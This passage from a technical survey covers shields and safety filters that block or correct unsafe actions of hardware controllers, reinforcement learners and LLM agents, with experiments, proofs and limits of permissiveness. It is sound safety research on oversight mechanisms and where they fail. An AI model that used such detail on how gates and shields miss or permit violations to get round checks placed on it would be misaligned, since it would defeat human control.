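| Only the conversation | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| An instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The instruction, and a gate that refuses violations | 98% |

The gate rejects a booking if the step is cancelled, blocked or already done, unless the user has ordered a repeat. The agent learns on the next turn that the booking failed. The last two rows differ only in these rejections, which account for a difference of 14 percentage points. That difference was no longer significant when the model reasoned before each turn.

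Zhang and colleagues point out that a gate limited to refusing actions cannot make the agent take a step it has forgotten. Refusals also do harm when the gate is wrong about the situation. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from free text when an action is due, a smaller model scored lower with the gate's decisions enforced than with the conversation alone.

### What was the controller about to do?

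An agent that is notified of a refusal can change its plan, but a hardware controller is not notified and continues as if its output had gone through. After a correction, the shield therefore has to evaluate a controller whose internal state no longer matches what is happening outside it. Bloem and colleagues use their traffic light example to explain this difficulty.

The shield can enforce two of the three rules without memory: no green on both roads at once, and red on both roads for an emergency vehicle. With three logic gates, it can allow a green for the highway unless there is an emergency, and a green for the farm road unless there is an emergency or the highway has green.

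The difficulty comes from the third rule, that both roads must have red before green switches from one to the other. Suppose the farm road has green, there is no emergency, and the controller orders green for both roads. The shield can safely leave the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot tell from the faulty output which of these the controller should have ordered. Suppose the controller then orders green for the highway alone. This order is correct if the earlier output should have been "both red", but it is a second error if the earlier output should have been "farm road green", because the red phase is missing.

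Bloem and colleagues give the controller the benefit of the doubt. They assume that it was going to produce one of the allowed outputs, and they keep track of every state to which such an output would have led. Computer scientists call this a *subset construction*, because each state of the new automaton stands for a set of states of the old one. Without an emergency, it works as follows:

| Possible states so far | Controller orders both green | Highway green | Farm road green | Both red |
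|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway green | error; highway green or both red | highway green | error; highway green or both red | both red |
| Farm road green | error; farm road green or both red | error; farm road green or both red | farm road green | both red |
| Both red | error; any of the three | highway green | farm road green | both red |
| Farm road green or both red | error; any of the three | highway green | farm road green | both red |

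The last row shows how the uncertainty disappears. If the controller now orders green for the highway, only "both red" fits that output, so the shield drops the other possible state and counts no new error. It counts an error only when the output fits none of the possible states. During an emergency, any output except "both red" is an error, and the next state is always "both red".

The shield uses the set of possible states only to evaluate the controller. The real lights must obey the rules whatever the controller proposes, so a separate copy of the safety automaton tracks the outputs the shield actually sends.

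### At most k steps of deviation

The choice of correction affects how long the shield must override the controller. Suppose the controller switches straight from green on the farm road to green on the highway and stays there. If the shield first keeps the farm road green, it must show red on both roads in the next step, so it overrides the controller for two steps. If it immediately turns both lights red, it can follow the controller in the next step and overrides it for only one.

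Bloem and colleagues call a shield *k-stabilising* if it deviates from the controller's output for at most k consecutive steps after an error, including the step of the error. They find such a shield by solving another safety game. In each turn, the environment chooses both the input and the controller's output, and the shield then chooses the final output. The shield loses if the final output breaks a rule or differs from the controller's output outside a recovery period. The program first tries k = 1 and raises k by one until the shield has a winning strategy or k reaches a limit set by the user.

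The definition assumes that errors are rare. If the controller makes a second error before the recovery period is over, the shield enters a fail-safe mode and stays there. It still enforces the rules, but nothing limits its deviations, so the controller may permanently lose its influence. A 1-stabilising shield never enters this mode because its recovery period ends with the step of the error. For larger k, the designer can instead restart the count at k after every error. This treats all errors alike but makes it less likely that a suitable shield exists.

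For some rules, no k is large enough, even after a single error. In an example by Bloem and colleagues, a controller with two output signals must either keep the first on and the second off forever, or keep the first off forever. Suppose it starts with both on, which fits neither pattern. The shield has to commit to one pattern, and if the controller then follows the other, the shield must overrule it at every later step.

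*Admissible shields*, a later development, also cover such rules. Where some shield can guarantee recovery within a fixed number of steps, an admissible shield does so in the smallest possible number. Where none can, it picks a correction that lets the deviation end as soon as possible if the controller cooperates. The rules still hold, but a quick recovery then depends on the controller. In the example with two signals, the shield commits to one pattern, and the deviation ends at once if the controller follows the same one.

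A shield that recovers quickly can still stop the controller from fulfilling its duties. Suppose an arbiter, a circuit that shares out access, must repeatedly serve two devices, but a recurring fault makes it grant access to both at once when the rules allow only one. A shield that always corrects this to "device 2 only" deviates for just one step each time, but device 1 never gets access. The designer can prevent this by adding a condition to the game that the corrected outputs must fulfil any duty the controller's own outputs fulfil, though the game is then no longer a pure safety game.

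### The hardware experiments

Bloem and colleagues' program generated a 1-stabilising shield for all three traffic rules in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield's circuit had 41 gates and 5 one-bit latches. They attached the shield to a controller with two planted bugs. At one rare moment, the controller switched the green light from the farm road to the highway without a red phase, and for emergency vehicles it turned only the highway red. Each bug caused one wrong output in a run of 15 steps. The shield changed those two outputs to "both red" and passed on the other 13 unchanged.

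A second test used an arbiter for AMBA, ARM's standard for the shared connections, or buses, on a chip. Once a locked burst of four transfers has begun, no other access may begin until it is over. The 1-stabilising shield for this rule had 77 gates and 4 latches. Bloem and colleagues planted a bug that made the arbiter count the first transfer even if the bus was not ready for it, so that it started the next burst too early. The shield blocked this start, but the arbiter then waited for the end of a burst that had never begun. No new access started until its count had run out, so the bus lost a whole burst after the shield changed a single output. The number k limits how long the shield's output differs from the controller's, but not how long the controller remains out of step with the bus.

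Bloem and colleagues also combined several AMBA rules to see how the computing time grows:

| Rules combined | States of the safety automaton | Output signals | Smallest k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | unknown | over 1 hour |
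| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | unknown | over 1 hour |

These times depend on more than the number of states. Two combinations each had 12 states, but the one with three output signals took a tenth of a second, while the one with seven ran for over an hour. The subset construction also adds to the computation, because an automaton with n states has up to 2ⁿ sets of possible states. Bloem and colleagues do not expect this to matter much in practice, since the critical rules for a design are usually few and often need only one state.

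Deadlines can also make shields larger and slower to compute. Bloem and colleagues tried ten common patterns of LTL rules and turned eventualities into safety properties by adding a time limit. For "p happens within 256 steps", computing the shield took 33 seconds and produced a circuit with 134 gates. Another pattern requires p to happen within a time limit after q and before r. Raising that limit from 12 to 16 steps increased the computing time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the circuit from 2,901 to 13,140 gates.

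## What does a shield do to a reinforcement learner?

A shield changes which actions a learner can try and what happens when it tries them. Alshiekh and colleagues showed that the learner still faces an ordinary MDP, so existing results about learning algorithms apply. The actions the shield removes determine whether the learner also learns faster or finds a better policy.

### An MDP with fewer actions

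Many of the experiments on shielding use Q-learning. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state and lowers α at a suitable pace, the estimates converge to the true values. Choosing the action with the highest estimate is then optimal.

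A preemptive shield, which gives the learner a list of safe actions, changes only the set of actions over which the learner takes the maximum. Alshiekh and colleagues build a new MDP whose states are pairs of an environment state and a shield state. In each of these paired states, the learner can take only the actions that the shield allows, and their transition probabilities and rewards are unchanged. The result is a standard MDP, so every algorithm that converges on standard MDPs also converges with the shield. With a post-posed shield, which replaces unsafe actions, the new MDP keeps all actions, but an unsafe action has the effect of its replacement.

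This argument works only if the learner can observe the shield's state. Suppose a learner that controls the water tank observes only that the level is 50 litres. If it proposes to close the valve, the shield blocks the action when the valve has been open for one second but allows it when the valve has been open for three. The outcome depends on something the learner cannot observe, so the process is no longer an MDP in terms of its observations. Adding the shield's state to the observation solves the problem. Rules that need no memory, such as "never touch a wall", don't require this addition if the current observation also determines the state of the environment model.

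*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) applies the same idea to a shield that becomes less strict as it gains information. The shield starts with loose bounds on unknown quantities in the environment and uses a limited "safety budget" to tighten them. The agent sees the current bounds and the remaining budget, so it can learn to choose actions that yield useful information.

The other condition is that if the shield chooses a substitute action, it must draw it from a fixed probability distribution over safe actions. The distribution may depend on the state and the proposed action, but if it changed over time, the learner would be estimating values for a changing environment. The simplest way to meet this condition is to always use the same substitute for the same state and proposed action.

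This argument guarantees that a learner converges with a shield only if it would converge without one. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) points out that Q-learning with a table has a convergence guarantee, but deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network estimates the values, does not. Each update to the network's weights changes the estimates for many states at once. A shield keeps a deep learner safe, but the learner may still settle on a poor policy.

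### How good is the best shielded policy?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that the right kind of shield costs nothing compared with the best safe policy. Their *safety filter* φ works like a post-posed shield but applies directly to the original environment, which may have continuous states. It turns every unsafe action into a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. Training behind the filter amounts to training in an environment with

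P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)),

where P gives the transition probabilities and r the rewards.

A safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them and the policy earns the same reward with or without it. Conversely, any policy run through the filter behaves like some safe policy. The highest reward achievable with the filter is therefore the same as the highest reward achievable by a safe policy, and a policy that comes within ε of the optimum when run through the filter also comes within ε of the best safe policy.

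The theorem assumes that training starts in a safe state, that the environment and the rewards don't change, and that the filter blocks nothing it could safely allow. A shield built from a coarse model of the environment may not meet the last assumption. The best safe policy may also earn much less reward than a policy that takes risks.

### Punish the proposal or credit it?

After a post-posed shield has replaced action a with a′, the learner can update its estimate for a′ as usual, but it also has to decide what to record for a. Suppose a robot beside a wall proposes to go north, the shield sends it east, and the move earns 2 points. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The learner can assign "north" a punishment, say −10 points, or credit it with the 2 points.

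With the credit, "north" and "east" look equally good in this cell, and the final policy may propose either. This is harmless as long as the shield replaces every "north" with "east". *FAITH* (2026) uses this approach with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts a neural network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. PPO changes the probability of the proposed action based on the filtered run's reward. That reward contains no safety penalty, so the learner doesn't have to trade safety against the task, but it still adapts to the filter's interventions.

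If the learner is punished for choosing an unsafe action, it can learn that the action is unsafe without ever executing it. But the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, for instance because the learner rarely or never encountered some of them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the punishment.

A preemptive shield creates the same dependence in another way, because the learner gets no information about blocked actions. Suppose a Q-learner starts with all estimates at zero and every step gives a reward of -1. The estimates for allowed actions become negative, while the estimates for blocked actions stay at zero. If someone then removes the shield, the learner ranks the blocked actions highest.

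### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) tested shielded learners in several settings. In a 9-by-9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15-by-9 grid world, it had to visit two regions and avoid an opponent that circled the centre. The robot used tabular Q-learning, with a reward for completing the tour and a penalty for breaking a safety rule.

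Only the unshielded learners had negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the smaller grid, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward. An unshielded learner without the large penalties and a shielded learner that ranked three actions both reached it.

In the larger grid, only the learner with three ranked actions and no penalties found the optimal path. A ranking of three allows up to four updates per step, one for each rejected action and one for the substitute, compared with two for a single rejected proposal. This may explain why ranking helped, but not why the penalty made a difference. In theory, a penalty on unsafe proposals leaves the values of safe actions unchanged.

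The other tests used more varied learners:

| Task | Learner | Safety rule | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a simulated car clockwise around a block | Deep Q-network that sees position and heading | Do not hit a wall | Faster learning and no crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Play Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine | Deep Q-network that sees only the screen | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not without divers while there is enough oxygen | No violations and about the same score |
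| Save energy in the water tank | Q-learning and SARSA, a related algorithm | Keep the level between the limits and each valve setting for three seconds | The same optimal policy in much less time |

The shielded learners thus did at least as well as the unshielded ones and usually learned faster, though the shield did not speed up learning in Seaquest. In both grid worlds, however, the shield came from an exact model of the environment, so it did not need to block harmless actions.

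### When removing actions speeds up learning

The experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also used exact models. The paper's tool, TempestPy, comes with MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. TempestPy automatically generates the environment model for each world. In the tests, PPO chose only from the allowed actions. The tool can also replace unsafe actions after the learner has chosen, but this may bias what the learner infers from its rewards.

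In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal along a slippery cliff above lava. The shields allowed a small risk, 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In the second test, an adversary patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The adversary kept catching the unshielded agent, and its reward stayed low. These results are averages over five runs. So far the tool handles only small state spaces.

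Oh and colleagues found that how much a filter improves learning depends on the task. They trained a simulated car with and without a filter in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. The filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could then stop safely. The filtered car had no safety violations across five runs of each task. In the Circle task, the car earns more for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. It learned much faster with the filter and reached a higher final reward. In the Goal task, where the car drives to a fixed point past four pillars, the filter did little to speed up learning, and the final reward was about the same.

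Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward in the Circle task draws the car toward the wall, so an unfiltered learner wastes much of its training on crashes. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway. According to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, a shield also helps when rewards are rare, because it makes episodes longer and gives the learner more chances to come across a reward.

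Removing actions in some states can also keep a learner from suppressing useful actions in others, as Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They used masks, which set the probability of certain actions to zero, to exclude impossible and catastrophic actions. They derived these masks from the known rules of a game, whereas computing a shield from a safety game also involves looking ahead to later steps.

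Suppose an agent walks along a corridor toward a staircase. The action "descend" is useless everywhere except on the stairs, so an unmasked learner lowers its probability at every cell of the corridor. Because the neural network uses the same weights for all states, the probability also falls on the stairs, before the agent has ever been there. For a simplified network with n actions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that after T updates this probability is at most

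e^(−K_T) / n,

where K_T adds up the downward pushes from all updates so far. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, the probability of descending on a staircase fell from about 2.3 percent to less than 0.01 percent within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1 percent for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the learner makes no such updates. The same mechanism is an argument against punishing blocked proposals, since a punishment in one state could suppress an action that is safe and necessary in another.

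Masking mainly helped agents learn faster. In one comparison, masked agents reached a return of 1.0 after 63 percent of the training frames, and unmasked agents after 84 percent. In Craftax, the same type of network ended with a return of 45.6 with the mask and 43.9 without it.

Sometimes a learner makes no progress unless a mask removes some of its actions. In one task from Stappert and colleagues, the agent may turn off a company's air conditioning up to three times a day, for 15 minutes each, to keep electricity use below a limit. It learns only at the end of the day whether it has succeeded. An agent that chooses randomly between "on" and "off" uses up its three chances after six periods on average, long before most of the day's load is known. Without a mask, the trained agents solved none of the test cases. With a mask that allowed "off" only when the forecast was high, they solved 100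 percent with perfect forecasts and between 34 and 85 percent with noisy ones. With weaker masks, which allowed "off" at moderate forecasts, they again solved none.

### Taking the shield away

A learner that does well behind a shield may do badly without it. Könighofer and colleagues measured this in 2022 with their two-player Snake game. They trained deep Q-learners with a reward that encouraged risky attacks on the other snake. One learner had no shield and another had a shield that only blocked actions. Two more received a penalty of 100 points for each blocked action, one with a strict shield and one with a lenient shield. Each learner then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

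| Shield during training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks only | 698 | 906 |
| Strict, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The penalties helped, but not enough to match the learner that had trained without a shield. Könighofer and colleagues suspect this is because the shield penalises an action that *could* lead to a collision several moves later, and the learner never experiences the collision itself. The evidence that shielding helps learning is mixed. All shielded learners earned more reward during training, but the last column shows that the final policies differed little with the shield on. The difference was large in an earlier test with a much simpler learner, where, with the shield on, the learner trained behind it won 96 of 100 games and the one trained without it won 54.

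The dependence was even stronger in the experiments of Zabounidis and colleagues. When they removed the mask, the agent's return in Craftax dropped from 45.6 to −0.9. The network had never learned to recognise invalid actions because the mask had always excluded them. When they also trained the network to predict the mask, the return without the true mask rose to 43.2. But a predictor that is usually right can't replace a shield that guarantees the agent will follow a safety rule.

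*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that a designer may discard the shield once the learner has found an optimal policy. This can work if the designer records which safe action the learner chose in each state and the agent follows this record exactly. It fails if the agent keeps exploring, or if someone removes the mask from a network that has never learned about the blocked actions. The paper recommends keeping the shield when the policy has no safety guarantee.

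### When a shield hides a better policy

Removing an action does not lower the best achievable return if some optimal policy never uses that action. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) build shields on this principle in *Safety Through Permissibility*. They call an action non-permissible if it cannot lead to an optimal return, and they block such actions along with unsafe ones to reduce exploration. They assume that every unsafe action brings the lowest possible reward and ends the episode, so that no optimal policy includes an unsafe action.

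The rule behind a mask may be only roughly right. Stappert and colleagues trained an agent to reorder stock and tested two masks based on a standard rule of thumb. One allowed only orders near the rule's, and the other only orders at least as large. With fixed delivery times and a lost sale costing four times as much as storing an item, the masks lowered the average cost from 5.33 to 5.06 and 5.16. When the two costs were equal, the rule was no longer close to optimal, and the masks raised the average cost from 2.11 to 2.19 and 2.20 because they excluded better orders that the unmasked agent had found.

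A shield can also be too strict about real risks. In Könighofer and colleagues' experiments with a more cautious snake, a strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision. The opponent sometimes finished its own apples first, and the learner earned slightly less than with a lenient shield.

The problem is worst when the shield depends on what the learner has explored. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers a designer who knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A program estimates the probabilities from the learner's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. With little data, the program has to treat many harmless actions as risky. The shield then blocks those actions, so the learner never collects the data needed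 to show they are harmless and stays on the first acceptable route it finds.

Brorholt and colleagues let the learner ignore the shield during the 5 percent of steps when it explores at random. In two of their five environments, learners that always had to obey the shield missed better routes. The exception weakens the protection that the shield was meant to provide during training.

Their "gravity" environment makes it possible to separate the cost of safety from the cost of poor estimates. The agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions:

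| Shield | Final reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Computed from estimates | 8.27 | about 4% |

The unshielded learner earned the most but almost always crashed, so most of its advantage over the second learner was unavailable to any reasonably safe policy. The second and third learners had nearly the same risk but very different rewards, so a much better policy existed at that level of safety, and the learner behind the estimated shield did not find it.

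Updating the shield more often did not reliably increase the reward. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes gave a final reward of −2.32 with no unsafe episodes, while updating every 2,000 episodes gave 12.92 with 8.2 percent unsafe episodes. In an environment with sinkholes, the more frequent updates gave the higher reward. Each update also changes the environment the learner faces, so the convergence argument for a fixed shield no longer applies directly. In three environments, the reward dropped after the first update and recovered as the learner adapted.

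A more cautious shield did not always make the final policy safer. In a simulation of two aircraft on a possible collision course, the learner first found an imperfect route and gathered most of its data there. The cautious shield rated this route as safer than less familiar ones and kept the learner on it, even when a safer one might have existed.

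## Is there always one most permissive shield?

A shield that blocks more than necessary can keep a learner from reaching better policies, as the experiments with estimated probabilities showed. Designers therefore want a maximally permissive shield, one that is safe and allows everything that any other safe shield allows. Such a shield exists for every safety property that can be enforced, but it may not exist for duties or for rules that tolerate some risk.

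### Why it exists for safety properties

A shield based on a safety game allows exactly the actions in Safe(g, l), meaning those that keep the game in the winning region W. The induction given earlier proves that this shield is safe. It is also maximally permissive. If another shield allows an action that takes the game out of W, the environment can then force a violation within a finite number of turns, whatever the agent and the shield do, so that shield is not safe. Every safe shield therefore allows only actions in Safe(g, l), and the shield based on the game allows all of them.

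This remains true if the other shield remembers the whole run. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, proved that every safety game has a largest winning strategy, where a strategy may allow several moves at once, as a shield does. This strategy depends only on the current game state. A designer can therefore merge two safe shields by allowing whatever either allows. The agent may then follow one shield at one step and the other at the next, but each step still leads to a state in W.

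Which shield is most permissive depends on the environment model. In the model of the water tank, up to 2 litres per second can flow in, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. If the designer knew that the pump never delivers more than 1 litre per second, the shield could allow opening the valve at up to 96 litres, because an open valve would add at most 3 litres in three seconds. But while the model allows 2 litres per second, no safe shield can allow opening the valve above 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues require only a conservative model, which can be coarse, so even a maximally permissive shield may block actions that are safe in the real environment.

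### Why it fails for duties

Suppose a travel agent must eventually book a flight, and at each step it can either book or compare prices again. Every state is then in the winning region, because the agent can still book. A shield that allows every action that stays in the winning region would therefore let the agent compare prices forever and never book.

A shield can enforce the duty by setting a limit, such as at most 10 comparisons and then only the booking. A limit of 11 or a million also works. A maximally permissive shield would have to allow everything that each of these shields allows, so it would allow one more comparison after any number of comparisons. It would then allow endless comparing, which breaks the duty, so no maximally permissive shield exists. In fact, every working shield can be made more permissive by raising its limit by one, and it will still enforce the duty.

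Bernet and colleagues proved that a game has no largest winning strategy unless it is essentially a safety game, in which every infinite run that stays in the winning region wins. Suppose some infinite run stays in the winning region but loses. For every number n, the system has a winning strategy that allows the first n steps of this run and then switches to a strategy that is sure to win, or switches earlier if the environment leaves the run. The switch is possible because the run is still in the winning region. A largest winning strategy would have to allow the first n steps for every n, so it would allow the whole losing run and would not be a winning strategy.

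A deadline solves the problem by turning the duty into a safety property. With a limit of 10 comparisons, the game again has a largest winning strategy. But the duty doesn't determine the limit, so the designer has to choose one.

### Permissive strategies

Bernet and colleagues have a more modest goal, which is to find a strategy that allows every run allowed by at least one memoryless winning strategy. They call such a strategy *permissive*. The moves a memoryless strategy allows depend only on the current state.

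Suppose a system has three states, A, B and C. It can move from A to B or C, from C only to B, and from B to A, or it can stay at B. It wins if it visits C only finitely often. One memoryless winning strategy forbids the move from A to C, and another forbids the move from B to A. A strategy that allowed every move allowed by either one would let the system loop through A, C and B forever. A permissive strategy needs some memory to prevent this. It could forbid C after one visit or after a few. Both strategies are permissive, but the second allows more.

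To find a permissive strategy, Bernet and colleagues turn the game into a safety game by adding a counter. The counter records visits to states such as C that the system may visit only finitely often, and the system loses when the count exceeds the number of such states. Every run of a memoryless winning strategy stays within this limit. A run that exceeded it would visit one of these states twice. Because the strategy has no memory, it would also allow the loop between the two visits to repeat forever, so it would not be a winning strategy.

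The full method covers parity games, in which every state has a number and the system wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A designer can turn any LTL rule into a parity game, if necessary by adding states that record the past. The counter works like an odometer with one digit for each odd number in the game. The resulting safety game can be exponentially larger than the parity game, but the algorithm doesn't have to build it. For each state, it stores only the highest counter reading from which the system can still win.

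For the travel agent, the only memoryless winning strategy is to book at once. The flight is still unbooked in only one state, so the counter has a limit of one, and this method's permissive strategy also allows only immediate booking. The designer could raise the limit, but would again have to pick a number.

### Strategy templates

A strategy template avoids choosing a number in advance. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, mark the system's moves in the game graph in three ways:

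- The system must never make an *unsafe* move.
- It may make a *co-live* move only finitely often.
- A *live group* is a set of moves that make progress. If a run passes infinitely often through states where these moves begin, the system must make at least one of them infinitely often.

In the travel example, the live group contains only the booking. The template therefore permits every finite delay and rules out an endless one, so it captures all winning strategies. It is a condition on whole runs and doesn't determine at which step another comparison becomes unacceptable, so it is consistent with the result of Bernet and colleagues.

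In other games, even a template leaves out some winning strategies. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to a charger. It can drive there directly or take a side road, where the environment sends it either to the charger or back to where it started. One winning strategy is to try the side road first and drive directly only after being sent back. If the environment always sends the robot to the charger, the robot never drives directly. The template excludes this strategy because it has a live group containing only the direct route, which requires the robot to keep taking that route. Anand and colleagues mention older templates by Baier and colleagues that capture all winning strategies, but these take longer to compute and become much more restrictive when a designer combines several goals.

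Anand and colleagues compute their templates about as fast as standard algorithms solve the same games. For a goal that the system has to reach again and again, the program works backward from the goal. It first collects all states from which play reaches the goal whatever either player does. It then finds the system's moves that lead into this set and makes them a live group. It adds to the set the states where these moves start, and repeats the process until the set covers the whole winning region.

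A designer can add a new rule by computing its template separately and combining the markings. Sometimes the combination leaves a state without a usable move, for instance when one rule marks as co-live a move that another rule needs for progress. The program then requires the system to eventually stop visiting that state, and recomputes the templates. The program can therefore miss some states from which the system could win, though it found the full winning region in all 1,400 test games.

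### From a template to a shield

A shield that uses a template has to decide how long to tolerate delay. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, make this decision gradually. They assume that the agent has a trained policy that assigns a probability μ(a) to each action a. The shield changes these probabilities at every step:

- It sets the probability of an unsafe action to 0.
- It lowers the value of a co-live action to μ(a) − γ × (number of times the agent has taken it so far).
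- It raises the value of an action in a live group to μ(a) + γ × (number of missed opportunities since the agent last took an action from the group).

Here γ is a positive number that sets how strongly the shield enforces the duties. It is not the discount factor from reinforcement learning. The shield then sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Finally, it removes every action whose probability is at most a threshold θ and rescales again.

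Suppose a robot in a workshop stays with probability 0.9 and leaves for the charger with probability 0.1, and leaving is the only action in the live group. With γ = 0.1, after ten steps in the workshop the value for leaving rises to 1.1, while the value for staying remains 0.9. After rescaling, the robot leaves with probability 0.55. If θ is 0.05, the shield removes staying as an option after 170 steps. With γ = 1, it does so after 17 steps. The operator can change γ during the run, for example when the battery is low.

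Anand and colleagues prove that if the run starts in the winning region, the shielded policy follows the template and therefore fulfils the duties. They also prove a limit on how much the shield interferes. For any fixed number of steps, the designer can choose γ and θ so small that every run of this length that could still satisfy the rules is almost as likely as without the shield. If the agent can win from every state, its discounted reward also stays as close to the original as the designer wants. A smaller γ reduces interference but allows a longer delay, so no setting is best for every purpose. Their system for language models, MENTOR, applies such templates to tool calls.

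### Why it fails when some risk is acceptable

A designer who finds the worst-case reasoning of a safety game too strict may prefer to accept some risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask what a shield can guarantee if the agent may reach a bad state with a probability of at most ν. Ideally it would have two properties:

- *Strong safety:* With the shield, every agent stays within the limit ν.
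- *Strong permissiveness:* The shield never interferes with an agent whose policy already stays within the limit.

When the limit ν is 0, the shield that allows only risk-free actions has both properties. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues give an environment in which no shield has both.

Their example for ν = 0.5 begins with a fair coin flip. Heads leads to one state and tails to another, and in each state the agent chooses between a safe action and a fatal one. An agent that takes the fatal action only after heads, or only after tails, has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. An agent that takes it in both cases has a risk of 1.

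Suppose the coin shows heads and the agent proposes the fatal action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If it blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that chooses the fatal action only after heads. If it allows the action, it must block the fatal action after tails, because otherwise an agent that always chooses the fatal action would have a risk of 1. But then it interferes with an agent that chooses the fatal action only after tails. Heck and colleagues extend the argument to other limits by adding a chance event that sometimes decides the outcome before the coin is flipped.

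The shield observes only one run, but risk also depends on the other runs that could have happened. This doesn't matter in a safety game, where each run has to be safe on its own. But if a rule tolerates some risk, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't occur in the observed run.

### Limiting the risk of each action

One practical approach is to check each action against the safest alternative. Let V_min(s) be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q_min(s, d) be the lowest risk that remains possible after the agent makes choice d. A choice can be a single action or a set of probabilities for several actions. A *δ-shield* allows a choice if

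δ × Q_min(s, d) ≤ V_min(s),

where δ is between 0 and 1. This is the test from the Snake game, but without a limit on the number of steps.

These shields guarantee no overall limit, because acceptable risks can add up. In an example by Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two, it can take a safe action or one that is fatal with probability 0.1. The last stage always has a risk of 0.1. The lowest possible risk is therefore 0.1 at every stage. A risky action raises it to

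0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows this, since half of 0.19 is less than 0.1. But an agent that takes both risky actions has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is over a limit of 0.2. With 20 risky stages before the last one, the shield would allow the risky action at each, and an agent that took them all would have a total risk of about 0.89.

A δ-shield can also be too strict. As in the Snake game, it blocks every risky action when a risk-free one is available, even in an environment where no policy could exceed the limit.

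### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield can add up risk over the whole run instead of checking each action separately. It then needs an assumption about what the agent would have done in situations that did not occur. Heck and colleagues define one shield for the most favourable assumption and one for the least favourable.

The *optimistic shield* treats the agent as if it would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It starts with a budget of ν − V_min(s₀), the difference between the limit and the lowest possible risk from the initial state s₀. Each choice uses up part of this budget, namely

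Pr(h) × (Q_min(s, d) − V_min(s)),

where Pr(h) is the probability of the run so far, given the agent's choices. The shield allows any choice as long as the total stays within the budget. After that it allows only the safest actions.

The *pessimistic shield* treats the agent as if it would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It uses the highest risks, V_max(s) and Q_max(s, d), in place of the lowest ones. For each choice, the agent earns a credit of

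Pr(h) × (V_max(s) − Q_max(s, d)).

The shield allows only the safest actions until the credit, including that for the proposed choice, reaches V_max(s₀) − ν.

In the three-stage example with a limit of 0.2, suppose an agent tosses a coin at the first stage to choose between the safe and the risky action. The optimistic shield has a budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The coin toss uses 0.045 of that budget, so the shield allows it. The pessimistic shield requires a credit of 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss provides only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it and makes the agent take the safe action.

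In the example with heads and tails, the optimistic shield has a budget of 0.5. The fatal action uses exactly 0.5 after either result, because each result has probability 0.5. The shield therefore allows it in both cases, and an agent that always takes it has a risk of 1. The pessimistic shield requires a credit of 0.5, but the fatal action earns none, so the shield blocks it in both cases.

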